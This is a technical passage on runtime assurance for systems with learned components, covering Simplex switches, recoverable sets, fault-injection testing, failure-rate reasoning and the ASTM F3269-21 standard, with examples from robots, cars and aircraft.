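If engineers store one recoverable set for all conditions, it has to be small enough for the worst of them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. They derived one recoverable set from almost 1.2 million simulations of the fallback controller. On a simulated square track, a deliberately undertrained neural network strayed up to 2.75 m from the path by itself, and up to 0.94 m when the system could switch to the fallback controller. The second figure was within the limit but above the 0.68 m maximum indicated by the earlier simulations, which had not covered corners as sharp as those on the track.

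Switching also reduced the average speed from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s. After each intervention, the fallback controller kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the simulations.

The 2026 work, by researchers in Freiberg and Lisbon, replaces the single set with one for each range of path curvature. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the bend, so a curvature of 0.2 per metre means a radius of 5 m. The robot's state consists of its sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. Before the robot drives, engineers carry out these steps for each fallback controller:

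1. They find an ellipse of states close to the path, xᵀPx ≤ c, in which the fallback controller steadily brings the robot back to the path at any curvature. The matrix P sets the shape of the ellipse and c its size.
2. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges, for instance from 0.85 to 0.95 per metre.
3. For each range, they take a block of starting states and calculate everywhere the robot could go from there in 3.5 seconds. They use polynomials to describe the curved sets, which reduces the wrapping effect.
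4. If the robot always stays within 1 m of the path and enters the ellipse, they add the block to the recoverable set for that range. If not, they split the block and try again, up to a fixed number of times.

This took about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop. Jäger and colleagues tried 24 versions of a simple controller that steers towards a point further along the path, and kept two. The one that drives at 1 m/s has a larger recoverable set than the one that drives at 1.5 m/s.

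In operation, the decision module estimates which curvatures the robot may meet before a recovery would be complete. It then takes the intersection of the recoverable sets for all of those ranges:

R_now = the states that are in R_k for every curvature range k that is now possible

The intersection is large on a straight stretch, where few ranges are possible, and shrinks before a junction. The pedestrian example is simpler because every state from which the car can stop on a wet road is also recoverable on a dry one. The intersection of those two sets is the wet-road set, so using it is the same as applying the strictest requirement among the situations not yet ruled out. A left-hand and a right-hand bend, however, each have recoverable states that the other lacks, so their intersection is smaller than either set.

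Jäger and colleagues say that the intersection guarantees recovery even if the curvature changes during the recovery. This seems to need a further argument, because each stored calculation covers a single range of curvature for the whole recovery. A robot could start in a state that is recoverable on both bends, follow the left-hand bend for a second, and arrive in a state from which it could no longer recover on the right-hand one. The simulations included many changes of curvature and did not reveal such a failure, but they do not prove that recovery is guaranteed.

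### Several fallback controllers and the rule for handing back

With two fallback controllers, a command from the primary controller is acceptable if at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. The decision module checks the faster-recovering one first and records which one passed. If neither could recover from the state predicted for a later command, the recorded controller takes over. One cycle earlier, the decision module had found that the present state was in that controller's recoverable set.

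During the recovery, the decision module may switch to the other fallback controller if that one is faster and could also recover from the predicted state. It never switches back to the slower one in the same recovery, so the two cannot keep alternating. For this robot, it also waits until the robot is heading towards the path.

The primary controller gets command back when the robot is well inside the ellipse:

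xᵀPx ≤ αc

Here α is at most 1, and a lower value requires the robot to come closer to the path before the switch. A check of the robot's state replaces the fixed wait of 12.45 seconds.

### Three stages of tests

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable sets. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of four set-ups, on random paths with curvatures of up to 0.95 per metre. In every run, a fault reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The decision module predicted the state only one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot always stayed within 0.98 m of the path.

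In these runs, adding a second fallback controller brought a small improvement. With both fallbacks, the primary controller stayed in control until the robot was 0.44 m from the path on average, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds with only the slower fallback and 2.3 seconds with only the faster one.

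The second stage used Gazebo, a robot simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and the third used the real robot. In both, the robot drove in circles while the researchers injected steering faults. The table shows the largest deviation from the path for each prediction time.

| Predicted time | Matching equations | Gazebo, circle | Real robot, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
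| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip and the time the motors need to respond. With a one-cycle prediction, the robot had often left its true recoverable set before the fallback took over. A longer prediction triggers the switch earlier, which compensates for the missing physics. With a 0.5-second prediction, each fallback controller kept the real robot within 1 m when used alone, but when they were used together, the robot exceeded the limit three times in 43 interventions. These failures happened when the decision module switched directly to the faster controller.

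With a prediction time of 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions. Even if these were independent trials, they would show only that the violation rate is below about 4%, at 95% confidence. The proof applies to the equations, and the evidence for the real robot comes from tuning the prediction time until the violations stopped. Jäger and colleagues want to include wheel slip and motor delays in the advance calculation to make this tuning unnecessary.

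Finally, the robot drove along a real urban route under a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The decision module predicted 0.6 seconds ahead and intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m. This suggests that the switch need not interfere much with a reasonably good controller, but three runs with about one intervention each are too few to test safety.

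The approach was fast on the real robot. Over 81,749 decisions, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a control cycle of 50 ms. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained why. The premise about timing also requires a proven maximum, which the longest observed time does not provide.

The curvature estimate is another weak point. The robot calculates it by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it uses few points, noise causes false alarms, but if it uses many, it may underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend and use a recoverable set that is too large. The team used few points in the idealised simulations and many in Gazebo and on the real robot.

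### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex switch in which the pilot is the primary controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if recovery began now and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a buffer, rather than storing a recoverable set. If the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over. It always rolls the aircraft to wings level and then pulls up at 5 g, holding this manoeuvre only until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

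The developers ranked doing no harm as the system's first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, during landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If the navigation system had failed, for example, an automatic recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off.

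According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To avoid unnecessary recoveries, the developers needed to know when an attentive pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system must switch before the aircraft leaves the recoverable set, but not so early that it pre-empts an attentive pilot.

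In the May 2016 incident over Arizona, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so it would fall more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Waiting about three seconds longer for the unconscious pilot to respond would have used up all the height left after the recovery.

This recovery shows that the system can work in the situation it was built for, but a single success doesn't show how often it works. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, and test pilots trusted the system more when they learned of this figure. If it meant that 98% of recoveries succeed, the system would be a great improvement for pilots, who rarely need rescuing but would otherwise have no protection when they do. The same figure would be poor for a learned controller that needed rescuing once an hour, because the fallback would fail about once every 50 hours.

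### More than one switch

A large system may need switches at several levels. A nested design for an uncrewed aircraft has separate switches for the controller that stabilises the aircraft, the guidance, the flight plan and the mission. The stabilisation switch can react to a loss of stability within a fraction of a second, while the mission switch can reject a task that the aircraft could not complete safely.

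Fallback controllers at the same level can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and also to enter a no-fly zone. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can then verify each fallback separately, but the aircraft may enter the no-fly zone while avoiding the ground. An integrated design looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more to develop. A state that is in the recoverable set for each danger separately may not be recoverable for both together.

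Other monitors may prevent a switch. One checks whether the sensor data are fresh and plausible, and another blocks manoeuvres that would be dangerous at the moment, such as a sudden turn while two robots are connected. Either can also block a needed recovery, so engineers have to verify them as carefully as the fallback.

### When there is no safe state

A car can usually stop, and so can a drone that takes off and lands vertically, once it is on the ground. This makes invariance easy to show, because a vehicle at rest stays at rest. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so engineers can instead use a repeating path, such as a circle at a safe height, as the backup set. Each lap ends where the next begins, so an aeroplane that follows the path stays in the set.

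Spacecraft can do this without using their engines. Hobbs and colleagues consider a small spacecraft near another one that is in a circular orbit. At the right speed, the small one drifts around the other in an ellipse

x₁² + x₂²/4 = b²

where x₁ and x₂ are the distances between them in two directions. They are never closer than b, so any ellipse with b at least as large as the required separation is safe. A slight push would change the path, however, so the fallback controller still has to make corrections, and these use fuel.

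If fuel is part of the state, an aeroplane's holding circle is not a true backup set, because each lap ends with less fuel than it began with. The fallback has to include a landing, and a state is recoverable only if the aircraft can still reach a runway. Auto GCAS can pull an aircraft away from the ground but cannot land it, so if the pilot remained unconscious, the recovery would only have gained time.

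A stopped car may not be safe either, for instance in a traffic lane in thick fog. It counts as safe in the wall example because the only constraint there is not to hit the wall. Engineers can add the constraint that the car must not stand in a traffic lane, but the backup set then contains only lay-bys and similar places. Suppose the next lay-by is 2 km away and the car can drive at 30 km/h with its remaining sensors. The fallback controller then has to work for four minutes instead of a few seconds, and the car needs evidence that those sensors will last that long. Without that evidence, it should act before it enters the stretch without lay-bys.

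Sometimes the fallback controller is itself too complicated to verify, for example because it must search for a path through traffic. The decision module can then check each path the fallback controller proposes and store the latest one that is safe and ends in a backup set. If the search fails in the next cycle, the vehicle follows the stored path. This removes the need to trust the search, but the stored path is safe only while the assumptions behind it hold, so a path to the kerb is no longer safe if a cyclist has moved into the gap.

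If no backup set exists, engineers can still try to guarantee safety for a limited time. For example, they might be able to prove that a robot will not fall in the next ten seconds. The invariance argument no longer applies, because after one second under the fallback controller only nine seconds of the guarantee remain. Something else has to restore safety before the time runs out, such as a person who takes over or a restarted primary controller. The engineers also have to show that this help will arrive in time, which is often harder than proving that the robot can stay upright until then.

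## Testing the monitors and the switch

Ordinary driving reveals little about whether a monitor and its switch work, because they rarely have to act. If the car with the pedestrian detector needs its fallback controller once in 1,000 hours (an illustrative figure), testing it eight hours a day for a year would produce only about three such cases. Engineers therefore create faults on purpose (*fault injection*) and measure how well the system handles them.

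### Injecting faults

The faults should cover the sensors, the learned components, the monitors and the timing of the computations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes each fault by its type, activating condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. The table describes faults in the car the same way, using invented values.

| Target | Fault and severity | Starts when | Lasts | Expected hazard |
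|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Water covers a third of the lens | A pedestrian is 60 m ahead | 10 s | Late detection |
| Detector | Misses everyone more than 20 m away | The car reaches 50 km/h | Whole run | Late braking |
| Context monitor | Visibility reading stays at 200 m | The car enters fog | 30 s | The car keeps its speed |
| Timing | Decisions arrive 0.3 s late | The car needs its fallback | 5 s | The switch comes too late |

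Engineers then vary the severity of each fault and repeat it in different contexts, because a delay that does no harm at 30 km/h on a dry road may be fatal at 50 km/h on a wet one. They also need fault-free runs in the same contexts to count false alarms.

Where a fault enters the system determines which parts it tests. If engineers imitate fog by deleting the detector's output, a monitor that checks the camera image still receives a clear image. This is a good test of whether the switch responds to missing data, but it does not test whether the monitor detects fog. That requires real fog in front of the camera, which affects the detector and the monitor together.

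Poor training is a realistic fault for a learned component. Collins Aerospace used poor training in a demonstration with a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft by finding the runway's centreline in camera images. The engineers trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and an algorithm that detects edges in the image. The system relied on whichever estimate had the highest confidence, then commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

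The monitors intervened in both cases. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), a paper on the demonstration, concludes in its abstract that the design can keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The slides show selected runs and give no rates of missed hazards or false alarms, so the demonstration is evidence that the design can work but does not establish how often it does.

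### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an engineer needs to know.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of hazardous runs with no alarm while recovery was still possible |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour of driving with a positive margin |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the hazard to the alarm |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the alarm until the margin is positive again or the car has stopped somewhere safe |
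| Lost performance | Extra travel time, or time under the fallback controller, in runs without a fault |

To calculate these, the test team has to know the true margin, so it needs a simulator or a test track with its own measuring equipment. If the team relied on the car's sensors, a pedestrian the sensors missed would not appear in the test results either.

Engineers should report a monitor's longest detection delays as well as its average, because a low average can include dangerously long delays. At 15 m/s, the car travels 6 m during a delay of 0.4 s, which is more than its 5 m buffer. A monitor with an average delay of 0.2 s may still take 1 s in one case out of 20.

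A high detection rate is also not enough, as Tsai and Hariri's driving simulation illustrates. The faults they injected into a car's mission commands made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use so much of its budget that it couldn't finish. They tested each method against the same traffic and faults in 108 runs.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Interventions per run |
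|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex switch that checks vehicle safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts vehicle safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex switch detected no mission faults because a car can drive past a checkpoint without coming near a collision. Tsai and Hariri chose the faults for this property, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the switch. It does show that a switch protects only the requirements engineers give it. The current-state monitor detected 41% of the faults, but usually too late, and its many interventions did not raise the number of completed missions.

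Thirty runs with the predictive monitor failed, and 24 of those involved a failure of vehicle safety. The fallback controller had intervened in all 30. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback, which can slow down and keep its lane but cannot plan a new route. But detection was late or absent in nine of the 30, so a better fallback alone would not have prevented every failure. In separate runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so the stated uncertainty of about eight percentage points in the success rate may be too small.

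### Finding the conditions worth testing

Engineers cannot test every fault in every context. One way to choose tests is to have software search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. He, Schumann and Yu did this in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* for a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline in the X-Plane flight simulator. Their analysis tool, SYSAI, runs the simulation, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next run expected to give the most information, often close to the boundary.

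This saves a lot of time. One run down the runway takes about three minutes, so the 299 failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% would take one simulator about 15 hours for each combination of fault and context. But runs near the boundary fail much more often than typical ones, so engineers need a separate random sample to estimate a failure rate.

In the SYSAI analysis, the network worked satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. He and Schumann's later paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turns this into a rule that allows the system to operate from 9 am to 2:30 pm. The paper also reports that performance drops after 2 pm, so the rule seems to allow at least half an hour too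 much.

The team also simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square at different positions in the image. In many positions it made no difference. Near the horizon and close to the aircraft's front wheel, it could make the system fail. A monitor that rejected every dirty image would therefore raise many false alarms, and the team designed a more selective one:

1. A conventional algorithm finds the blocked parts of the image.
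2. The monitor compares them with SYSAI's map of risky regions and calculates a weighted risk.
3. Rules in temporal logic filter out brief obstructions and other explanations, such as darkness.
4. The result goes to the switch, together with the results of the other monitors.

The rules run on R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), a monitoring system that evaluates temporal logic and can calculate probabilities. In the later version, the switch can choose between two networks. One performs better overall, but the other is less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when dirt appears in a critical region. If neither network is good enough, a conventional fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often the system may switch.

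The risky regions depend on the network's training, so engineers have to repeat the analysis after retraining it. The rules also need testing. In He and Schumann's list, the description of one rule has the system switch to network 1 when network 1 is already active, while the rule's formula refers to network 2. Replaying two recordings for each rule, one that should trigger it and one that should not, would reveal many such mistakes.

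Filtering out brief disturbances also delays the alarm. One rule allows a heading error of more than 10° to last for about ten seconds, and another permits taxi speeds of up to 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline drifts 8.7 m sideways in ten seconds. In many of the experiments the largest permitted deviation was 40 feet (12.2 m), so the aircraft would drift most of that distance before the alarm. He and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the filters prevent enough false alarms to justify the delay.

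### When the switch causes collisions

A test should compare each run with the same run without the switch, because an intervention can make matters worse. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, made this comparison for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their decision module used online reachability twenty times a second to compute the positions the car could reach within the next second if it kept following the current command. If any of these positions overlapped an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a fallback controller took over.

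The simulations covered three primary controllers at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with different numbers of cars and with or without obstacles. Each setting had five one-minute runs. The totals below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, with switch |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
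| Neural network that uses camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The switch helped the first two controllers greatly. With the gap-seeking controller, however, all ten collisions occurred at 0.5 m/s, in two settings where the controller alone had caused none. The fallback was an unverified, slower version of the same controller. Musau and colleagues assumed it was safe because they wanted to study the switching method. Testing only the two weaker controllers would not have revealed that the switch could also cause collisions.

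In later experiments, predicting further ahead eliminated all collisions, but the fallback then controlled the car much more often. Allowing for uncertainty also gave the fallback more control. When the decision module used exact values for the car's physical parameters and position, the neural network was in control 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty in the parameters, this fell to 45%. With 45% uncertainty and an estimated position, it fell to less than 2%.

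### Tests on real hardware

Simulations can leave out effects that make a switch fail, such as the wheel slip and motor delays that affected the delivery robot tested in Freiberg and Lisbon. A test that uses only stored images, such as the test of the CUBICS framework, cannot reveal these problems because nothing moves in response to the result.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested two real machines, an inverted pendulum and a four-wheeled rover. In both, a neural network ran in one part of the computer, while the monitor and the fallback controller ran in another. Software called a hypervisor kept the two parts separate, so a crash or attack in the network's part could not stop the monitor.

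The pendulum stands upright on a rotating arm and falls over without constant control. The monitor switched to the fallback when the state left an ellipse of recoverable states, and back to the network when the state was close to the centre. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback recovered it. They also tested the ellipse in simulation by sampling states on its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback did not fail from any of them.

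The decision module used the current state instead of predicting the next one, because computing time was short. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could therefore take the pendulum out of the recoverable set between two checks, although this never happened in their tests. The longest of 10,000 measured control loops took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available. Ten thousand loops amount to only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test could well produce a late result. The monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh, so a late result should trigger a switch rather than leave the pendulum uncontrolled.

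The rover drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. Its monitor limited the speed in two zones around obstacles and stopped the rover in a third. The researchers drove it toward a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor commanded a stop within one scanner cycle, or 100 ms. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

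The attack also undermined the assumption behind the small side zones. The researchers had kept these zones small to avoid false alarms in the narrow corridor, and justified this by the network's 1 m/s limit, which the attack removed. Driving the rover at a side wall at 2 m/s would have been a more demanding test.

Timing on real hardware can also differ from timing on a desktop computer. On the small racing car's own computer, about 1.6% of the reachability calculations at 1 m/s exceeded a time budget of 10 ms, or about 19 per minute. With a budget of 25 ms, about one every three minutes did. The control cycle lasts 50 ms, so not every overrun delays a command, but the car's ordinary operating system cannot guarantee a maximum calculation time.

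| Trial | Platform | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | Not specified in the slides | Selected runs with poorly trained networks |
| He and colleagues | Flight simulator | Maps of safe and risky conditions |
| Musau and colleagues | Simulator for collisions, simulator and real car for timing | Five runs per setting for collisions, 30 for timing |
| Nesti and colleagues | Real pendulum and real rover | Individual demonstrations |
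| Tsai and Hariri | Driving simulator | 108 runs per method |

The trials with the most runs were done in simulators, and the trials in which real machines recovered from faults were a few demonstrations. None of them gives a reliable estimate of how often hazards are missed on real hardware.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free checks. If one check in 10,000 has a fault, a million checks include 100 with faults and 999,900 without. The monitor catches 99 of the faults and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

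| Share of checks with a fault | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. If engineers test it on recordings of which half contain a fault, it will seem far more trustworthy than it will be on the road. They should measure the detection rate on faulty runs and the false-alarm rate on normal ones, then combine the two using a realistic frequency of faults.

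Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. At ten checks per second, this monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. A car could tolerate this if each alarm only made it take a second reading, but not if each one triggered the emergency brake. If the monitor required two alarms in a row, about half of its alarms would be correct, provided the errors are independent.

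Rare false alarms take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the car makes fewer than one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours of normal driving without such a stop.

### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Suppose the detector fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour, or one in a million hours. This is correct only if the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the failures that occur in operation. Engineers may have measured its miss probability with frozen images and broken cables, while most failures on the road come from fog.

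If c is the share of detector failures whose cause also disables the monitor, the miss probability is

m = c + (1 − c) · 10⁻³

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Undetected failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 hours |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 hours |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 hours |

A shared cause in only 1% of failures makes the system 11 times less safe than the simple product indicates. Improving the monitor in other conditions hardly helps. If it missed only one in 10,000 of the remaining failures, the rate in the third row would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Giving the monitor a sensor that works in fog would help much more.

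To look for shared causes of failure, testers can list everything the detector and the monitor both depend on, such as the camera, the power supply, the clock and the calibration data, and make each one fail in turn. They should also count how often both fail in the same run, instead of testing them separately and multiplying their failure rates.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that a system's two channels fail independently. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certain to fail sometimes. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

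Let p be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and q the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is not perfect, the worst possibility is that it fails every time A does. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p · q

The multiplication is valid because the situation doesn't affect whether B is perfect. Fog, for example, makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot make a perfect B imperfect.

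For the car, A could be the learned detector and the software that relies on it, and B a simple monitor with an emergency brake. If A fails at 10⁻³ per hour and engineers are 99% confident that B is perfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is ten times higher than the 10⁻⁶ from the earlier multiplication, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often A and B fail together. Engineers can also justify their confidence in B through proof and review of a small program, which can be much more practical than running thousands of fault-injection tests.

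A monitor is perfect only if its requirement and inputs are correct as well as its code. One that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road is imperfect even if its code has no errors, and so is one whose sensor fails in fog. The 1% doubt applies to the design that all the cars share, so it does not mean that one car in 100 has a faulty monitor. There is a 99% chance that the monitor works in the whole fleet and a 1% chance that it is flawed in every car, in which case each car's failure rate could be as high as 10⁻³ per hour.

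The bound also assumes that p and q are known. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, examine what engineers can claim when they are uncertain about both. Multiplying the best estimates of p and q can be too optimistic, because one mistake may affect both numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers have misunderstood the hazard. If they have understood it correctly, p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, but if they have misunderstood it, p is 0.1 and q is 1. The average values of p and q are about 0.011 and 0.109, and their product is 0.0012. Calculating the bound for each case and then averaging gives 0.010, more than eight times as much.

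The argument covers only failures that both channels miss. It does not cover harm from unnecessary interventions, such as the ten collisions with the gap-seeking controller, so engineers have to limit those interventions separately.

If the monitor is itself a neural network, most of the benefit disappears. Nobody can plausibly claim that a network trained to recognise pedestrians will never make a mistake, so q is practically 1 and the bound is just p, the same as with no monitor. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise restrict the bound to channels simple enough that they might be perfect, though they extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" ones.

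A learned monitor may still be useful, but engineers have to measure what fraction of the detector's failures it misses. Showing that this fraction is below 1% again requires 299 independent successes, in this case detector failures that the monitor catches. At 10⁻³ failures per hour, this takes about 299,000 hours of driving, or 34 years of nonstop driving by one car. Fault injection is much faster, but engineers then have to show that the injected faults resemble real ones.

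Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, acknowledge that a self-driving car's guards can hardly avoid learned perception, since they have to recognise other road users. They propose several layers of guards, with learned components in the outer layers and conventionally engineered ones at the core, and suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into very small parts. The rover's monitor is a conventional guard that uses laser distances and no neural network. It can stop for any object in front of it, which is enough in a corridor at walking pace. On a street it would also stop for a drifting plastic bag, and it could not tell that a child on the pavement was about to run into the road.

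## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

Engineers can complete the safety case for a conventional braking system before they sell the first car, but for a car with a pedestrian detector, part of the evidence doesn't exist until the car is on the road. They can show in advance that the car stops in time if there is no fog. A monitor then has to check for fog while the car drives.

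For each assumption of this kind, the safety case must specify a monitor and a response, with evidence that the monitor detects when the assumption fails and that the response takes effect in time. The response must also apply when the monitor's result is inconclusive. Engineers gather all this evidence before release, and only the monitor's readings come from operation.

### The argument for the car

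The claim is that the car, driving at up to 15 m/s on dry or wet city streets, can stop before reaching a pedestrian standing in its path. The table sets out the argument, with illustrative values mostly from earlier examples.

| Assumption | Monitor | Response if false or unknown | Evidence that the response is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians within 45 m | Visibility estimate for the road ahead, image check | Limit speed to suit the shorter range, such as 10.2 m/s for 30 m on a wet road | Slowing gently takes 45 m, and in tests the car recognised fog from further away |
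| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | Rain sensor, wheel slip, weather reports | Assume 3.5 m/s² and limit speed to 13.6 m/s | Slowing gently takes 25 m, and weather reports arrive minutes before the rain |
| The software reacts within 1 s | Timer outside the main computer | Emergency brake with its own sensor takes over | The brake's sensor finds people within 25 m, and the car needs 23.3 m to stop from 15 m/s on a dry road |

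Together the rows leave a gap, although each looks sound on its own. On a wet road, the second row allows 13.6 m/s. If the software then reacts too late, the car depends on the emergency brake, which needs 30.5 m to stop from that speed but detects pedestrians only within 25 m. The car would hit a pedestrian at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). The engineers have to lower the wet-road limit to 12.2 m/s or improve the emergency brake.

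Monitors cannot check every assumption. The claim covers a pedestrian standing in the road, but no sensor can rule out that a child will run out from behind a van 10 m ahead. The safety case should state this risk and argue that it is acceptable, for example because the car slows beside parked vehicles.

### What ASTM F3269-21 demands

For aircraft, a published standard already requires much of this argument. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is the second edition of the practice that Collins Aerospace referred to in 2020. ASTM, a standards body, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed ones. This still seems to be the latest edition. ASTM listed it as active in March 2026, and it was the last entry in ASTM's document history in June.

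The standard names five parts. The right-hand column applies them to the car.

| Part | Task | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Normally runs the system, without being trusted | Detector and the driving software that relies on it |
| Input Manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Checks on the range, age and consistency of sensor data |
| Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who has command | Comparison of capability with requirement |
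| RTA Switch | Passes on the selected command | Link to the brakes and throttle |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the system safe after a switch | Emergency brake |

The Safety Monitor and the RTA Switch together form what earlier sections called the decision module. The monitor uses two boundaries. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates a Recovery Function, and crossing the outer one means the runtime assurance has failed. In the fog example, the outer boundary was a detection range of 52.1 m and the trigger threshold was 54 m. Both boundaries may vary with the situation, but the designer has to determine them during design.

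All the parts except the Complex Function must be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the draft standard, explain that if the Complex Function would have needed the highest assurance level, the parts that guard it need that level too. The switch may take instructions only from the Safety Monitor and must always pass on exactly one command. The Recovery Function may use only data that the Input Manager has checked, and its output must be ready when the switch selects it.

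The standard requires very little of the Complex Function, which may be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code the applicant has never seen. ASTM recommends against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. It also recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of chattering, so a system with many needless interventions could still comply. F-16 pilots would probably have switched such a system off.

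The Input Manager cannot make a pedestrian detector trustworthy, because a false "no pedestrian ahead" passes every check on format, age and consistency. The emergency brake therefore needs its own source of information.

To determine where the system may operate, the designer first lists all the conditions in which the aircraft is expected to fly. For each Recovery Function, the designer then works out the set of conditions in which it demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe (D_RF), and for each monitor the set in which it demonstrably detects misbehaviour (D_M). The coverage is

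D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

At least one monitor and one Recovery Function must therefore work in every permitted condition. If the car's emergency brake is sufficient on wet roads only up to 12.2 m/s, and its monitor works only when visibility is at least 50 m, then wet roads are covered only when both limits are met. The designer must keep the system inside its coverage, or add monitors and Recovery Functions to extend it.

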